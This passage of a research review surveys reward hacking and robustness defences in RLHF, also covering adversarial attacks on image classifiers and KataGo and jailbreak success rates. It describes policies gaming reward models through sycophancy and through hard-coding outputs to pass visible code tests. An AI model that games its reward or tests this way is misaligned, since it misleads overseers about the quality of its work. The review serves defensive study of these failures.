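| Simple edits | 67% | 88% | 96% | 1.8% | 71 |
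| HotFlip | 74% | 68% | 97% | 2.0% | 76 |
| Shifted token numbers | 89% | 93% | 98% | 2.0% | 66 |
| Inserted sentences | 85% | 92% | 98% | 0.03% | 74 |
| Paraphrases | 93% | 94% | 99% | 2.2% | 61 |
| Combined | 63% | 65% | 97% | 0.03% | 83 |

None of the defences included the suggested-word attack in training, so it is the best test of how they would handle unforeseen attacks. Even with combined training, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, though it needed 83 steps instead of 49. Some of the altered answers may deserve their higher scores, since a well-chosen word can correct a mistake in the rejected answer.

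Training on either simple edits or HotFlip also helped against the other. Protection against edits did little to stop inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences nearly eliminated that attack and gave reward models some protection against edits, but it didn't reliably protect the search-engine models against them. Paraphrase training was the least useful defence overall, even though it had roughly halved the damage from Wu and colleagues' fixed alterations.

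These attacks adapted to each new model, because every search used that model's own scores. The searches also had a large budget, which mattered because the researchers found that smaller budgets made reward models look much more robust than they were. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the search budget.

The defences were far from complete, but they improved later policy training. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against an ordinary reward model and against a robust one that had received combined training, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the results. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02, the policy trained against the robust reward model won 46% of comparisons and the other policy won 40%. With a weaker penalty of 0.01, the figures were 46% and 43%. Both differences were statistically significant.

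The policies trained with robust reward models also stayed closer to their starting point, as one would expect if they exploited fewer errors. Stronger adversarial training made the reward model somewhat less accurate, but the resulting policies were about as good as those from the medium-strength version.

### Using the reward model's internal activity

An alternative to retraining is to look for signs of gaming inside the reward model. A typical reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and its final layer multiplies these by a list of weights, w, to get the score. *HARVE* (2026) compares h for good answers and for answers that game the score, to find directions associated with gaming. It then removes the part of w that points in those directions. For one direction u of length 1, the new weights are

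w − (w · u)u

and moving an answer along u no longer changes its score. The method needs only a small set of examples and no further training, and on eight reward models it worked better than fine-tuning. Its benchmark of 1,203 pairs covers 13 known patterns of gaming, and a policy could still exploit a pattern that lies in some other direction.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train a separate network to recognise gaming. They call it the Auditor. It reads h and estimates the probability A that an answer deserves its score. The Auditor learns alongside a policy called the Hacker, which is trained to raise

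R(x, y) + 0.5 · log A

subject to a KL penalty. If the Auditor gives an answer a 90% chance of being genuine, the Hacker loses only 0.05 points. If it gives 1%, the Hacker loses 2.3 points. The reward model itself doesn't change.

The Auditor needs examples of gaming, but a high-scoring answer from the Hacker may simply be good. The researchers select examples using

S = (1 − C) · G

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the answer people preferred, relative to the score gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C compares two directions inside the reward model, one from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer and the other from the rejected answer to the preferred one. It equals 1 when the directions match exactly.

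Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is 0.2, and the answer looks like a better version of what people wanted. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8, and the high score probably has another cause. The researchers also keep old exploits that the Auditor still misses and train on them again, so that it doesn't forget them.

In the second stage, they freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward R · A^γ, where γ is 2 or 3. When γ is 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, while one with A = 0.21 keeps about 4%. This works only when R is positive, because multiplying a negative R by a fraction would raise it.

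The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. For code, gaming means exploiting the visible tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs instead of solving the problem. The fourth column shows results for a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers without an Auditor.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Adv-RM | Retrained on Hacker's answers | With Auditor |
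|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming in code | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code passing hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the sycophancy that ordinary training had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Adv-RM was less effective against sycophancy and gaming in code, which Beigi and colleagues attribute to errors that its two reward models share. Retraining on the Hacker's answers helped more than Adv-RM did, but the Auditor reduced gaming further.

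The researchers attribute the remaining difference to the Auditor being a continuous check, while a retrained reward model is a one-time fix. But the Auditor is frozen too, so the policy faces a fixed scoring rule in both cases. A simpler explanation is that the Auditor, a separate network designed to detect gaming, learned more from the same examples than the reward model did.

It is less clear whether the Auditor would withstand a new attacker. The final policy trained against the combined score, but under a KL penalty and without an explicit incentive to search for exploits. Beigi and colleagues expected it to be a weaker attacker than the Hacker, and they report no test in which a new Hacker attacks the frozen Auditor. Among high-scoring answers, the Auditor missed 5% to 9% of known exploits, and a stronger optimiser could concentrate on those.

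The Auditor also has trouble detecting kinds of gaming it wasn't trained on. The researchers measured detection by the chance that the Auditor rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, where guessing gives 0.5. An Auditor trained on sycophancy or length scored at least 0.75 on the other, but transfer to or from gaming in code gave only 0.55 to 0.62. Gaming itself transferred more readily than detection did. When a Hacker was trained only to game code, with no direct reward for sycophancy, its sycophancy rate still rose from 36.2% to 58.7%.

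## What robustness research has achieved in other systems

Researchers have been defending image classifiers for more than a decade, compared with only a few years for reward models, and it is much easier to tell whether a defence works for a classifier. They have also tried to protect a Go program that plays far better than any person. In both cases the defences made attacks harder, but attackers nearly always found one that worked.

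### Small changes to images

Most of this work concerns changes too small for a person to notice. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs a standard set of four attacks that may change every pixel value slightly, then counts how many images a classifier still labels correctly.

DiffPure was one of the best defences in 2022. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it labelled 74% of ordinary pictures correctly and 43% of attacked ones, according to FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

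*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model and the most accurate ordinary classifier for each image dataset.

| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Robust model, ordinary images | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary classifier, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
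| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, accuracy under attacks of this size has risen by 19 points since DiffPure. All three records date from 2024, and the leaderboard has no newer entries, so unlisted models may do better. When images are changed in barely noticeable ways, the best listed ImageNet model is still wrong more than a third of the time.

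Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Some of the gap in the table comes from differences in network design, but robust ImageNet models still averaged 8.5 points below ordinary models of the same design. Some adversarially trained reward models have also lost ordinary accuracy.

A good score against one kind of change doesn't guarantee a good score against others. For ten leading CIFAR-10 models, *Auto-ART* (2026) found that worst-case accuracy across several kinds of small change was on average 23.5 points lower than accuracy in the usual test. Real attackers can also make other changes, such as rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object. FAR.AI cites evidence that training against one type of attack can make a classifier weaker against another.

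### Defences that later failed

Many published defences failed once somebody tested them properly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a typical sequence. Adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, like the one that made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Researchers then developed attacks that take many small steps. Others responded with defensive distillation, which attackers also broke.

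Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later evaluations showed most new defences of this kind were flawed. The attack that broke a defence often already existed when the defence was published. Some defences had only disrupted the standard search for attacks, for example by adding randomness, which attackers overcame by averaging over many random draws.

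This history is a reason to distrust early reports of robust reward models, especially when nobody has designed an attack for the particular defence.

### What a certificate guarantees

Certified defences try to end this cycle with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's label. The most flexible method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small change to the original image can shift only a limited share of the votes, so a clear majority is safe within a radius of

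r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautiously low estimate of the winning label's share of the votes, and p₂ is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.5, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.64, and a vote of 99% to 1% gives 1.16. More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

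Other methods calculate the range of values each layer of the network could produce, or build the network so that its output can change only slowly as its input changes. Both approaches restrict the network's design more than smoothing does.

*LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy is a lower limit on a classifier's true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper limit because a better attack might succeed.

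The accuracy that certified defences can guarantee has been poor on large image collections. FAR.AI reported that DensePure, a leading certified defence in 2022, had 84% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with certified accuracy of 77.8% for very small changes and 54.6% for changes three times as large. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended another certified method to models with more than a billion parameters and beat earlier work of its type by 8% at the larger of two change sizes. It still names weak results on collections like ImageNet as the main criticism of this approach.

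A certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, and the label may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that would earn a certificate for every image because it assigns them all to the same category. Adversarial examples can have certificates too. For a reward model, a similar certificate might guarantee that gibberish will keep its high score even if a few words change.

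### How little the guarantees cover

Adversarial training and certificates both apply to small regions around known images. An ImageNet classifier typically receives 150,528 numbers per picture, three colour values for each of 224 × 224 pixels. If each number can change by up to 4 in either direction, the region around one picture covers a fraction of all possible images that, written as a decimal, has about 226,000 zeros after the decimal point. Adding the regions around a million training pictures removes only six of those zeros.

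Nearly all the remaining images are meaningless static, so a classifier for holiday photographs doesn't have to handle them correctly. But a reward model has to score even answers very different from the labelled ones correctly, because a policy can produce them.

Robust training could still help outside these regions if it changes which features a network uses. A classifier that has learned to ignore faint pixel patterns may have to rely on ears, wheels and feathers, which are harder to fake.

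### Maximising a robust classifier's score

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues provided the best evidence for this idea in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). They generated a blurry random image that matched the average colours and layout of a category, then changed it step by step to raise a robust classifier's score for that category. This produced recognisable animals and objects. The same search against an ordinary classifier tends to produce noise, and earlier researchers had needed extra constraints to get recognisable pictures from one.

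The search went far beyond the region covered by training. On ImageNet, the classifier had trained against changes of up to 3 units, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, while the search could move 40 units from its starting point. In another experiment, with nine broad categories, training covered changes of up to 3.5 units and the search could move 300. Two images of this size can be at most 388 units apart when pixel values are between 0 and 1, so the 300-unit limit barely restricted the search.

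The ImageNet classifier was 45% accurate on ordinary pictures, far below the usual standard. It was still a good target for an optimiser, which fits the finding that a less accurate but more robust reward model can train a better policy. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) later found that a robust classifier also steers a modern image generator better than an ordinary classifier does.

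Some of the measured success was proxy gaming. The Inception Score, a common measure of generated images, is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, then the leading image generator. But on a measure that compares generated pictures with real ones, where lower is better, they scored 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers attribute the high Inception Score to their pictures being essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too.

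Robustness also didn't correct errors in what a classifier had learned about its target. One robust classifier, trained only to tell horses from zebras, seems to have associated horses with blue sky. When the researchers used it to turn images of zebras into horses, the method failed because the optimiser changed the images to fit what the classifier had learned, rather than what its designers wanted it to learn.

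### Errors among natural-looking images

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct search for such mistakes. The researchers took pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers and looked for pictures that the two labelled differently with high confidence, for example as a lion and a race car. The search could only use pictures that BigGAN can produce, so all of them contained object-like forms. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

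Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, between 48.6% and 51.3%. The average had to be 50%, because whenever one classifier in a pair agreed with a person, the other disagreed. The result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others.

Tests on 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these classifiers weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that scored better against standard attacks didn't agree with people more often.

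An older study that Reznik and colleagues cite points to a partial benefit. When a robust classifier and an ordinary one disagreed about a picture made in this way, people usually sided with the robust one, but when two robust classifiers disagreed, people often couldn't recognise anything in the picture.

A policy looks for high scores rather than disagreements, so it resembles Santurkar and colleagues' search more than this one. It may therefore do fairly well with a robust reward model that still has many errors. But Reznik and colleagues' pictures show that a search restricted to natural-looking inputs can still find errors. Similarly, the KL penalty keeps a policy near fluent text but may leave many fluent mistakes for it to find.

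### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

Robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than in images or text. The rules limit every move, nobody disputes who won, and learning to resist an opponent's tricks is part of learning to play. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than the best human players.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but couldn't see the network's weights. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

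The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It used 0.13% as much training compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. After the researchers added a rule against premature passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

Researchers trained a new attacker against a patched version of the Go program KataGo, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker beat the original KataGo in 97.3% of games, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against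 a KataGo program online.

Looking further ahead helped KataGo only modestly. The attacker's 97.3% win rate came from games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined a million positions, the attacker won 82% of 50 games, and at ten million it won 72%. Examining ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

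### Three attempts to defend it

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old attacker soon stopped winning. After further training against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant stones directly. KataGo's network combines information from small patches of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings of stones.

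| Defence | New attack | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known attacks, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on known attacks, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
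| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against a new attacker, usually through another version of the same trick. People see these versions as minor variations, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them, but the defended systems seem to have learned each one separately.

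The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the separately trained attacker could beat the defender when the defender searched little, but almost never when it searched moderately. The ninth-round attacker did better, but its training used 26% as much compute as the defender's, while the separate attacker's used less than 5%.

Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the Go program to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a program trained against enough different attacks might become fully robust, if researchers can find those attacks using less compute.

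A similar pattern appeared in quantum computing, where neural networks help correct hardware errors. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), adversarial training cut successful attacks on one weak spot by 96%. A new attacker then found another weak spot, which accounted for most of its successful attacks.

Reward models look harder to defend than KataGo. They aren't superhuman judges, answers can take almost any form, and each correction may need a person's time. The policies trained against them also use more compute relative to the defender. KataGo's attacker used a seventh of the defender's compute, while in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments ordinary policy training took six times as many GPU-hours as training the reward model. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the language model from which the reward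 model started, and much of ordinary policy training improves performance on the task rather than finding exploits. Developers of reward models do have the advantage of controlling the policy.

### Whether capability brings robustness

Robustness might improve automatically as models become more capable, in which case developers could simply wait. There are plausible arguments on both sides. A more capable model understands its inputs better and should be harder to fool with trivial changes. But attackers become more capable too, and people still fall for optical illusions despite their intelligence.

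Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) distrusted such arguments, so in *Safetywashing* they measured the relationship. They gave each of 26 chatbots a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then calculated how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking by robustness. For image classifiers, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet. In the table, 1 means the rankings are identical, and a negative number means more capable models tended to be less robust.

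| Test | What it contains | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions people wrote to fool older language models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE | Questions with typing errors, paraphrases and similar changes | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Word changes found by stronger attacks | 0.46 |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts people wrote to get past a chatbot's safeguards | −0.31 |
| TAP | Similar prompts written by a language model | −0.43 |
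| GCG | Strings of tokens found using a model's gradients | −0.28 |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult | 0.98 |
| PGD | Small pixel changes found using a classifier's gradients | −0.42 |

Greater capability helped with difficult but fixed questions, especially those chosen to fool older models. It didn't help with jailbreaks or gradient-based attacks. The negative correlations for chatbots are weak evidence that capability makes them less robust, because with 26 models a correlation weaker than about 0.39 could easily be chance. Jailbreak results also depend on how strictly developers train a chatbot to refuse requests, which has little to do with capability.

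The image result may arise partly because the researchers used 63 adversarially trained classifiers, and stronger robust training tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Among the 17 leading robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested, larger ones tended to do better on both ordinary and attacked images, so size seems to help when developers also train for robustness.

Newer chatbots are not steadily more robust either. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against its successor Fable 5, and 8.19% against the update Fable 5.1. The rate rose partly because Fable 5.1 refused fewer prompts, but attacks also succeeded more often when it did answer.

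Training a model specifically for robustness can achieve more than waiting for robustness to improve on its own. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking and a defending language model together. Attacks that adapt to the defender succeeded 45% to 62% of the time before this training and 7% to 25% afterwards. The most successful attack after training was GCG, whose unreadable strings differ most from the readable prompts used in training.

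The evidence on reward models and judges is also mixed. Larger reward models did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but larger judges didn't always do better in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Building a reward model on a newer or larger language model may make it more robust, but developers would have to test each version.

### Why robustness is harder to measure in language models

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, which a program can check. Schwinn and colleagues point out that language models have no such simple test. People disagree about which answers are harmful, and many answers fall between a refusal and a clearly harmful reply. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but in early 2025 Schwinn and colleagues warned that such judges were often only slightly better than guessing. Researchers also lack a good measure of how much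 an attack has changed a text, because altering one word can reverse its meaning while rewriting every sentence may preserve it.

Automatic attacks are also weaker on text than on images. An image attack can follow the gradient by adjusting each pixel value slightly, but a text attack has to change whole tokens, and the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. People have found jailbreaks that automatic attacks missed, so a low success rate for an automatic attack may be due to a weak attack rather than a robust model.

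Researchers can check a measurement of robustness by letting the attacker change an image without limit. The attack should then always succeed, since it can replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If a defence appears to withstand it, the test must be faulty. Automatic attacks on chatbots often fail even when there is no limit, so researchers can't use the check in the same way.

Reward models are easier to test in this respect because their output is a single number that a search can raise directly. A person or a good judge still has to decide whether a high-scoring answer is bad, but extreme failures, such as Zhang and colleagues' high-scoring gibberish, are obvious. A developer whose search finds nothing wrong with a new reward model should first consider that the search may have been too weak.

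## Limiting the optimisation and refreshing the labels

A reward model can be useful even when its developers know that a policy could exploit it. They can limit how hard the policy optimises against the reward model, or keep correcting the reward model with new human labels as the policy changes. Limiting optimisation means losing some real improvement, and new labels take people's time.

### KL penalties and early stopping

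The most familiar limit is the KL penalty in the standard training objective, whose strength developers set with the coefficient β. The right β depends on faults that nobody has found yet. Suppose one in a billion of the starting model's answers is an exploit that scores 5 points more than the rest. At the optimum of the training objective, exploits stay in the minority only if β is above 5/log(10⁹), or about 0.24. At that β, a genuine improvement worth half a point multiplies an answer's odds by only about 8, compared with 72 billion at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so a β large enough to block severe exploits also removes much of the benefit of training.

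In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had much the same effect on true quality as stopping earlier. Early stopping is simpler, but developers need a trusted measure of quality to know when to stop. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reply to counselling patients and, separately, to write short stories. The reward models' scores kept rising, while results on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. On the counselling benchmark, the best checkpoint scored 3.69, but the average over the last quarter of the run was 3.39. For stories, the figures were 58.9 and 56.0.

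Stopping at the right moment would have avoided those losses but also given up further gains. When Baldo and colleagues penalised exploits as they appeared, the late averages were 3.84 and 60.8, higher than the best checkpoints from ordinary training. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for methods that train on a steady stream of new labels. Earlier versions of these methods suddenly got much worse partway through training. A small change to the training signal prevented this collapse and produced better policies than going back to a checkpoint from before it or slowing the training to delay it.

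### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. Developers can average the scores, but one model's large error may still dominate the average. A more cautious approach is to use the lowest score, or to subtract the spread from the mean, so that an answer scores well only if the models agree that it is good.

In this example, three reward models score four answers, and the spread is the standard deviation of the three scores.

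| Answer | True value | Scores | Mean | Mean minus spread | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gibberish | −2 | 6, −1, −1 | 1.3 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Unusual, excellent answer | 2.5 | 4.5, 3, 0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Flattering, empty answer | 0 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Only one model overrates the gibberish, but that is enough for the mean to rank it above the ordinary good answer. Both cautious rules rank it last. They also rank the excellent answer below the ordinary one, because one model scores it too low. Both rules rank the flattering but empty answer first, because all three models overrate it and their scores have almost no spread to subtract.

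*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) cites two earlier studies of ensembles. Coste and colleagues proposed combining ensembles with cautious scoring rules, and found that plain averaging brought only limited improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues found, in the words of their title, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds of training. When each had 70 million parameters, averaging them was no better than using the newest one alone. With 160 million parameters, both averaging and taking the minimum worked much better. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that a single answer might combine separate exploits for different models. Even models with different faults therefore offer limited protection.

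Running several reward models also multiplies the computation needed for scoring. Asghari and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by attaching 100 small scoring networks to one large shared network, which added less than 5% to its size. These scorers inherit any errors in the shared network. However, the researchers used disagreement between the scorers to choose which answers people should compare next, so a shared error would waste a chance to learn but would not directly reward a bad answer.

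### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Quantilisation limits optimisation in a way that gives a guarantee. A developer starts with a distribution of answers known to be fairly safe, such as the output of a model that imitates people. The quantiliser ranks these answers by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1%, each answer in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest are never picked.

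No answer's probability can therefore rise by a factor of more than 1/q. If harm is any cost that is never negative, it follows that

average harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) · average harm under the trusted distribution

The bound holds however wrong the proxy is, even if an enemy designed it. If one trusted answer in a million is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 will be disastrous after sampling from the top 1%. Best-of-n sampling has the same bound with n in place of 1/q, because n draws can't make any answer more than n times as likely.

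A limit on KL divergence protects against rare disasters much less than a quantiliser does. A quantiliser that samples from the top 1% of the base policy's answers has a KL divergence from that policy of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could give an answer about 25% of the time that the base policy gives once in a billion samples. The quantiliser could give that answer at most once in ten million.

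But raising the rate of faulty answers by a factor of 1/q can still be too much. In the earlier worked example, one answer in 10,000 was faulty and outscored all the others. Sampling from the top 1% would return a faulty answer 1% of the time, and sampling from the top 0.01% would return only faulty answers. The 1/q limit also applies to excellent answers that the trusted distribution rarely produces, so quantilisation is a poor way to reach abilities far beyond those of the people or models being imitated.

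Long tasks weaken the guarantee further. If an agent picks from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely. Applying the method to whole plans avoids this, but the developer has to generate many complete plans for each one used. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests reducing the compute best-of-n needs by training a model to imitate the outputs it selects. The bound wouldn't automatically carry over to the new model, which might imitate them imperfectly.

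### Preparing for every plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do well under every reward that fits what the developer knows. They assume the developer knows how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, such as the starting model. If that correlation is r, every reward with the same correlation is a candidate for the true one. The policy solves

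maximise over π: minimum over candidate rewards R of the average of R under π

The researchers rescale the proxy and the candidates to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The inner minimum then has an exact formula:

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

P is the new policy's average proxy score. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. To calculate it, one divides each output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy, averages the squares of these ratios over the reference policy's outputs, and subtracts 1.

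The formula comes from splitting the true reward into r times the proxy and a remainder that is unrelated to the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. Nobody knows which behaviours the remainder rewards, and in the worst case it penalises every change in behaviour that the higher proxy score doesn't account for.

Chi-squared divergence penalises rare exploits far more heavily than KL divergence does. For a policy that always gives the faulty answer from the earlier worked example, the first term of the formula is about 5 and the second about 71, so the worst case is very poor and training would avoid that policy. In the standard objective with β at 0.02, the same policy earns a reward of 10 and a KL penalty of less than 0.2 points.

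The formula is also very pessimistic about ordinary optimisation. If the reward model in that example had no faulty answers, sampling from the top fifth by score would improve true value by about one standard deviation on average. But the improvement the formula guarantees is slightly below zero, and it falls further with stricter selection.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose management and tomato watering, and on a language model. They compared it with ORPO, an earlier method that subtracts a simpler chi-squared penalty from the proxy score. The new method had the best worst-case results and remained competitive on the true reward. In the language task, a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. An ensemble improved the true reward in this task only a little over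 the reference policy.

The new method's better worst-case results are partly to be expected, since it directly optimises worst-case performance. The researchers also excluded episodes in which a policy did something the reference policy had never done, where the guarantee doesn't apply. In a more independent test on the traffic and pandemic tasks, they randomly chose 1,000 candidate rewards at each of several correlation levels. The new method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

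In a second version, the candidates are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. This rules out bizarre rewards and shows which features the proxy might be misjudging. This version did best when the true reward used those features and worse when it depended on others. A developer also has to choose r without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, but the true correlation could still be lower.

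### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model has to stay reliable on the kinds of output that optimisation pushes the policy towards. Developers can target these outputs by having people compare answers from the current policy, retraining the reward model on those comparisons, and then continuing to train the policy.

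Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In the first round, true quality collapsed beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence and fell below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained whatever choices the researchers made. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than training it on only the latest ones.

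The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. Policies that restarted from the original model were the most reliable. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, training overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average true quality no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the original model and the previous policy gave steady gains on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

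These results support FAR.AI's proposal to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint after updating the reward model. In a stricter version, developers train the policy for one stage, collect human labels on its outputs, use them to correct the reward model, and retrain the policy from the start of that stage. They move on to the next stage only when people approve of the outcome. Ideally, the policy that moves on has never received reward for behaviour that people would reject. However, developers have to pay for the training and labels in every failed attempt.

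### Whether poor robustness only means more labels

A serious objection to the claim that reward models must be adversarially robust relies on repeated labelling. On this view, a reward model only has to reflect people's preferences among the answers the policy gives now, not among every possible answer. If the policy finds an exploit, it appears in the next batch of answers, people mark it down, and the reward model learns to score it lower. Each batch of labels makes it safe to optimise a little further, and a KL penalty keeps the policy from moving too far between batches.

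Poor robustness would then just mean needing more labels. Critics of the robustness argument expect that need to stay manageable, because larger models seem to learn from fewer labels and companies have strong commercial reasons to reduce labelling costs. Gaming a reward model doesn't require a clever policy, so the problem should appear early, when it makes products worse but isn't yet dangerous. The critics think the same reasoning applies to debate and other methods in which AI helps people judge. They accept that it holds only if the policy doesn't fool the people who give the labels, but they consider that a separate problem.

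Defenders of the robustness argument agree that enough rounds of labelling would probably produce a good reward model, and that a process which only moved from one exploit to the next would be useless rather than dangerous. Their main concern is how many labels a good reward model would need. If correcting one exploit also teaches the reward model about similar ones, the number might grow in proportion to the improvement developers want. If people have to correct most exploits individually, it might grow exponentially, and the reward model would then save little work compared with having people score the policy's answers themselves.

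The defenders also doubt that ordinary training would make a reward model robust, since even networks deliberately trained on adversarial examples are still vulnerable.

The defenders and critics also disagree about what to conclude from today's success with human feedback, which has made chatbots much more useful with relatively few labels. The defenders suspect that few labels were enough because the original language model could already do the tasks, so training only had to bring out the right behaviour. Teaching a model to do something better than any person might need far more training, and the policy could exploit the reward model faster than people could correct it. Developers under commercial pressure might then turn to cheaper and less reliable proxies. The critics reply that predicting the training text well may require a model to be smarter than the people who wrote it. If so,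 bringing out the model's existing abilities might be enough to exceed human performance.

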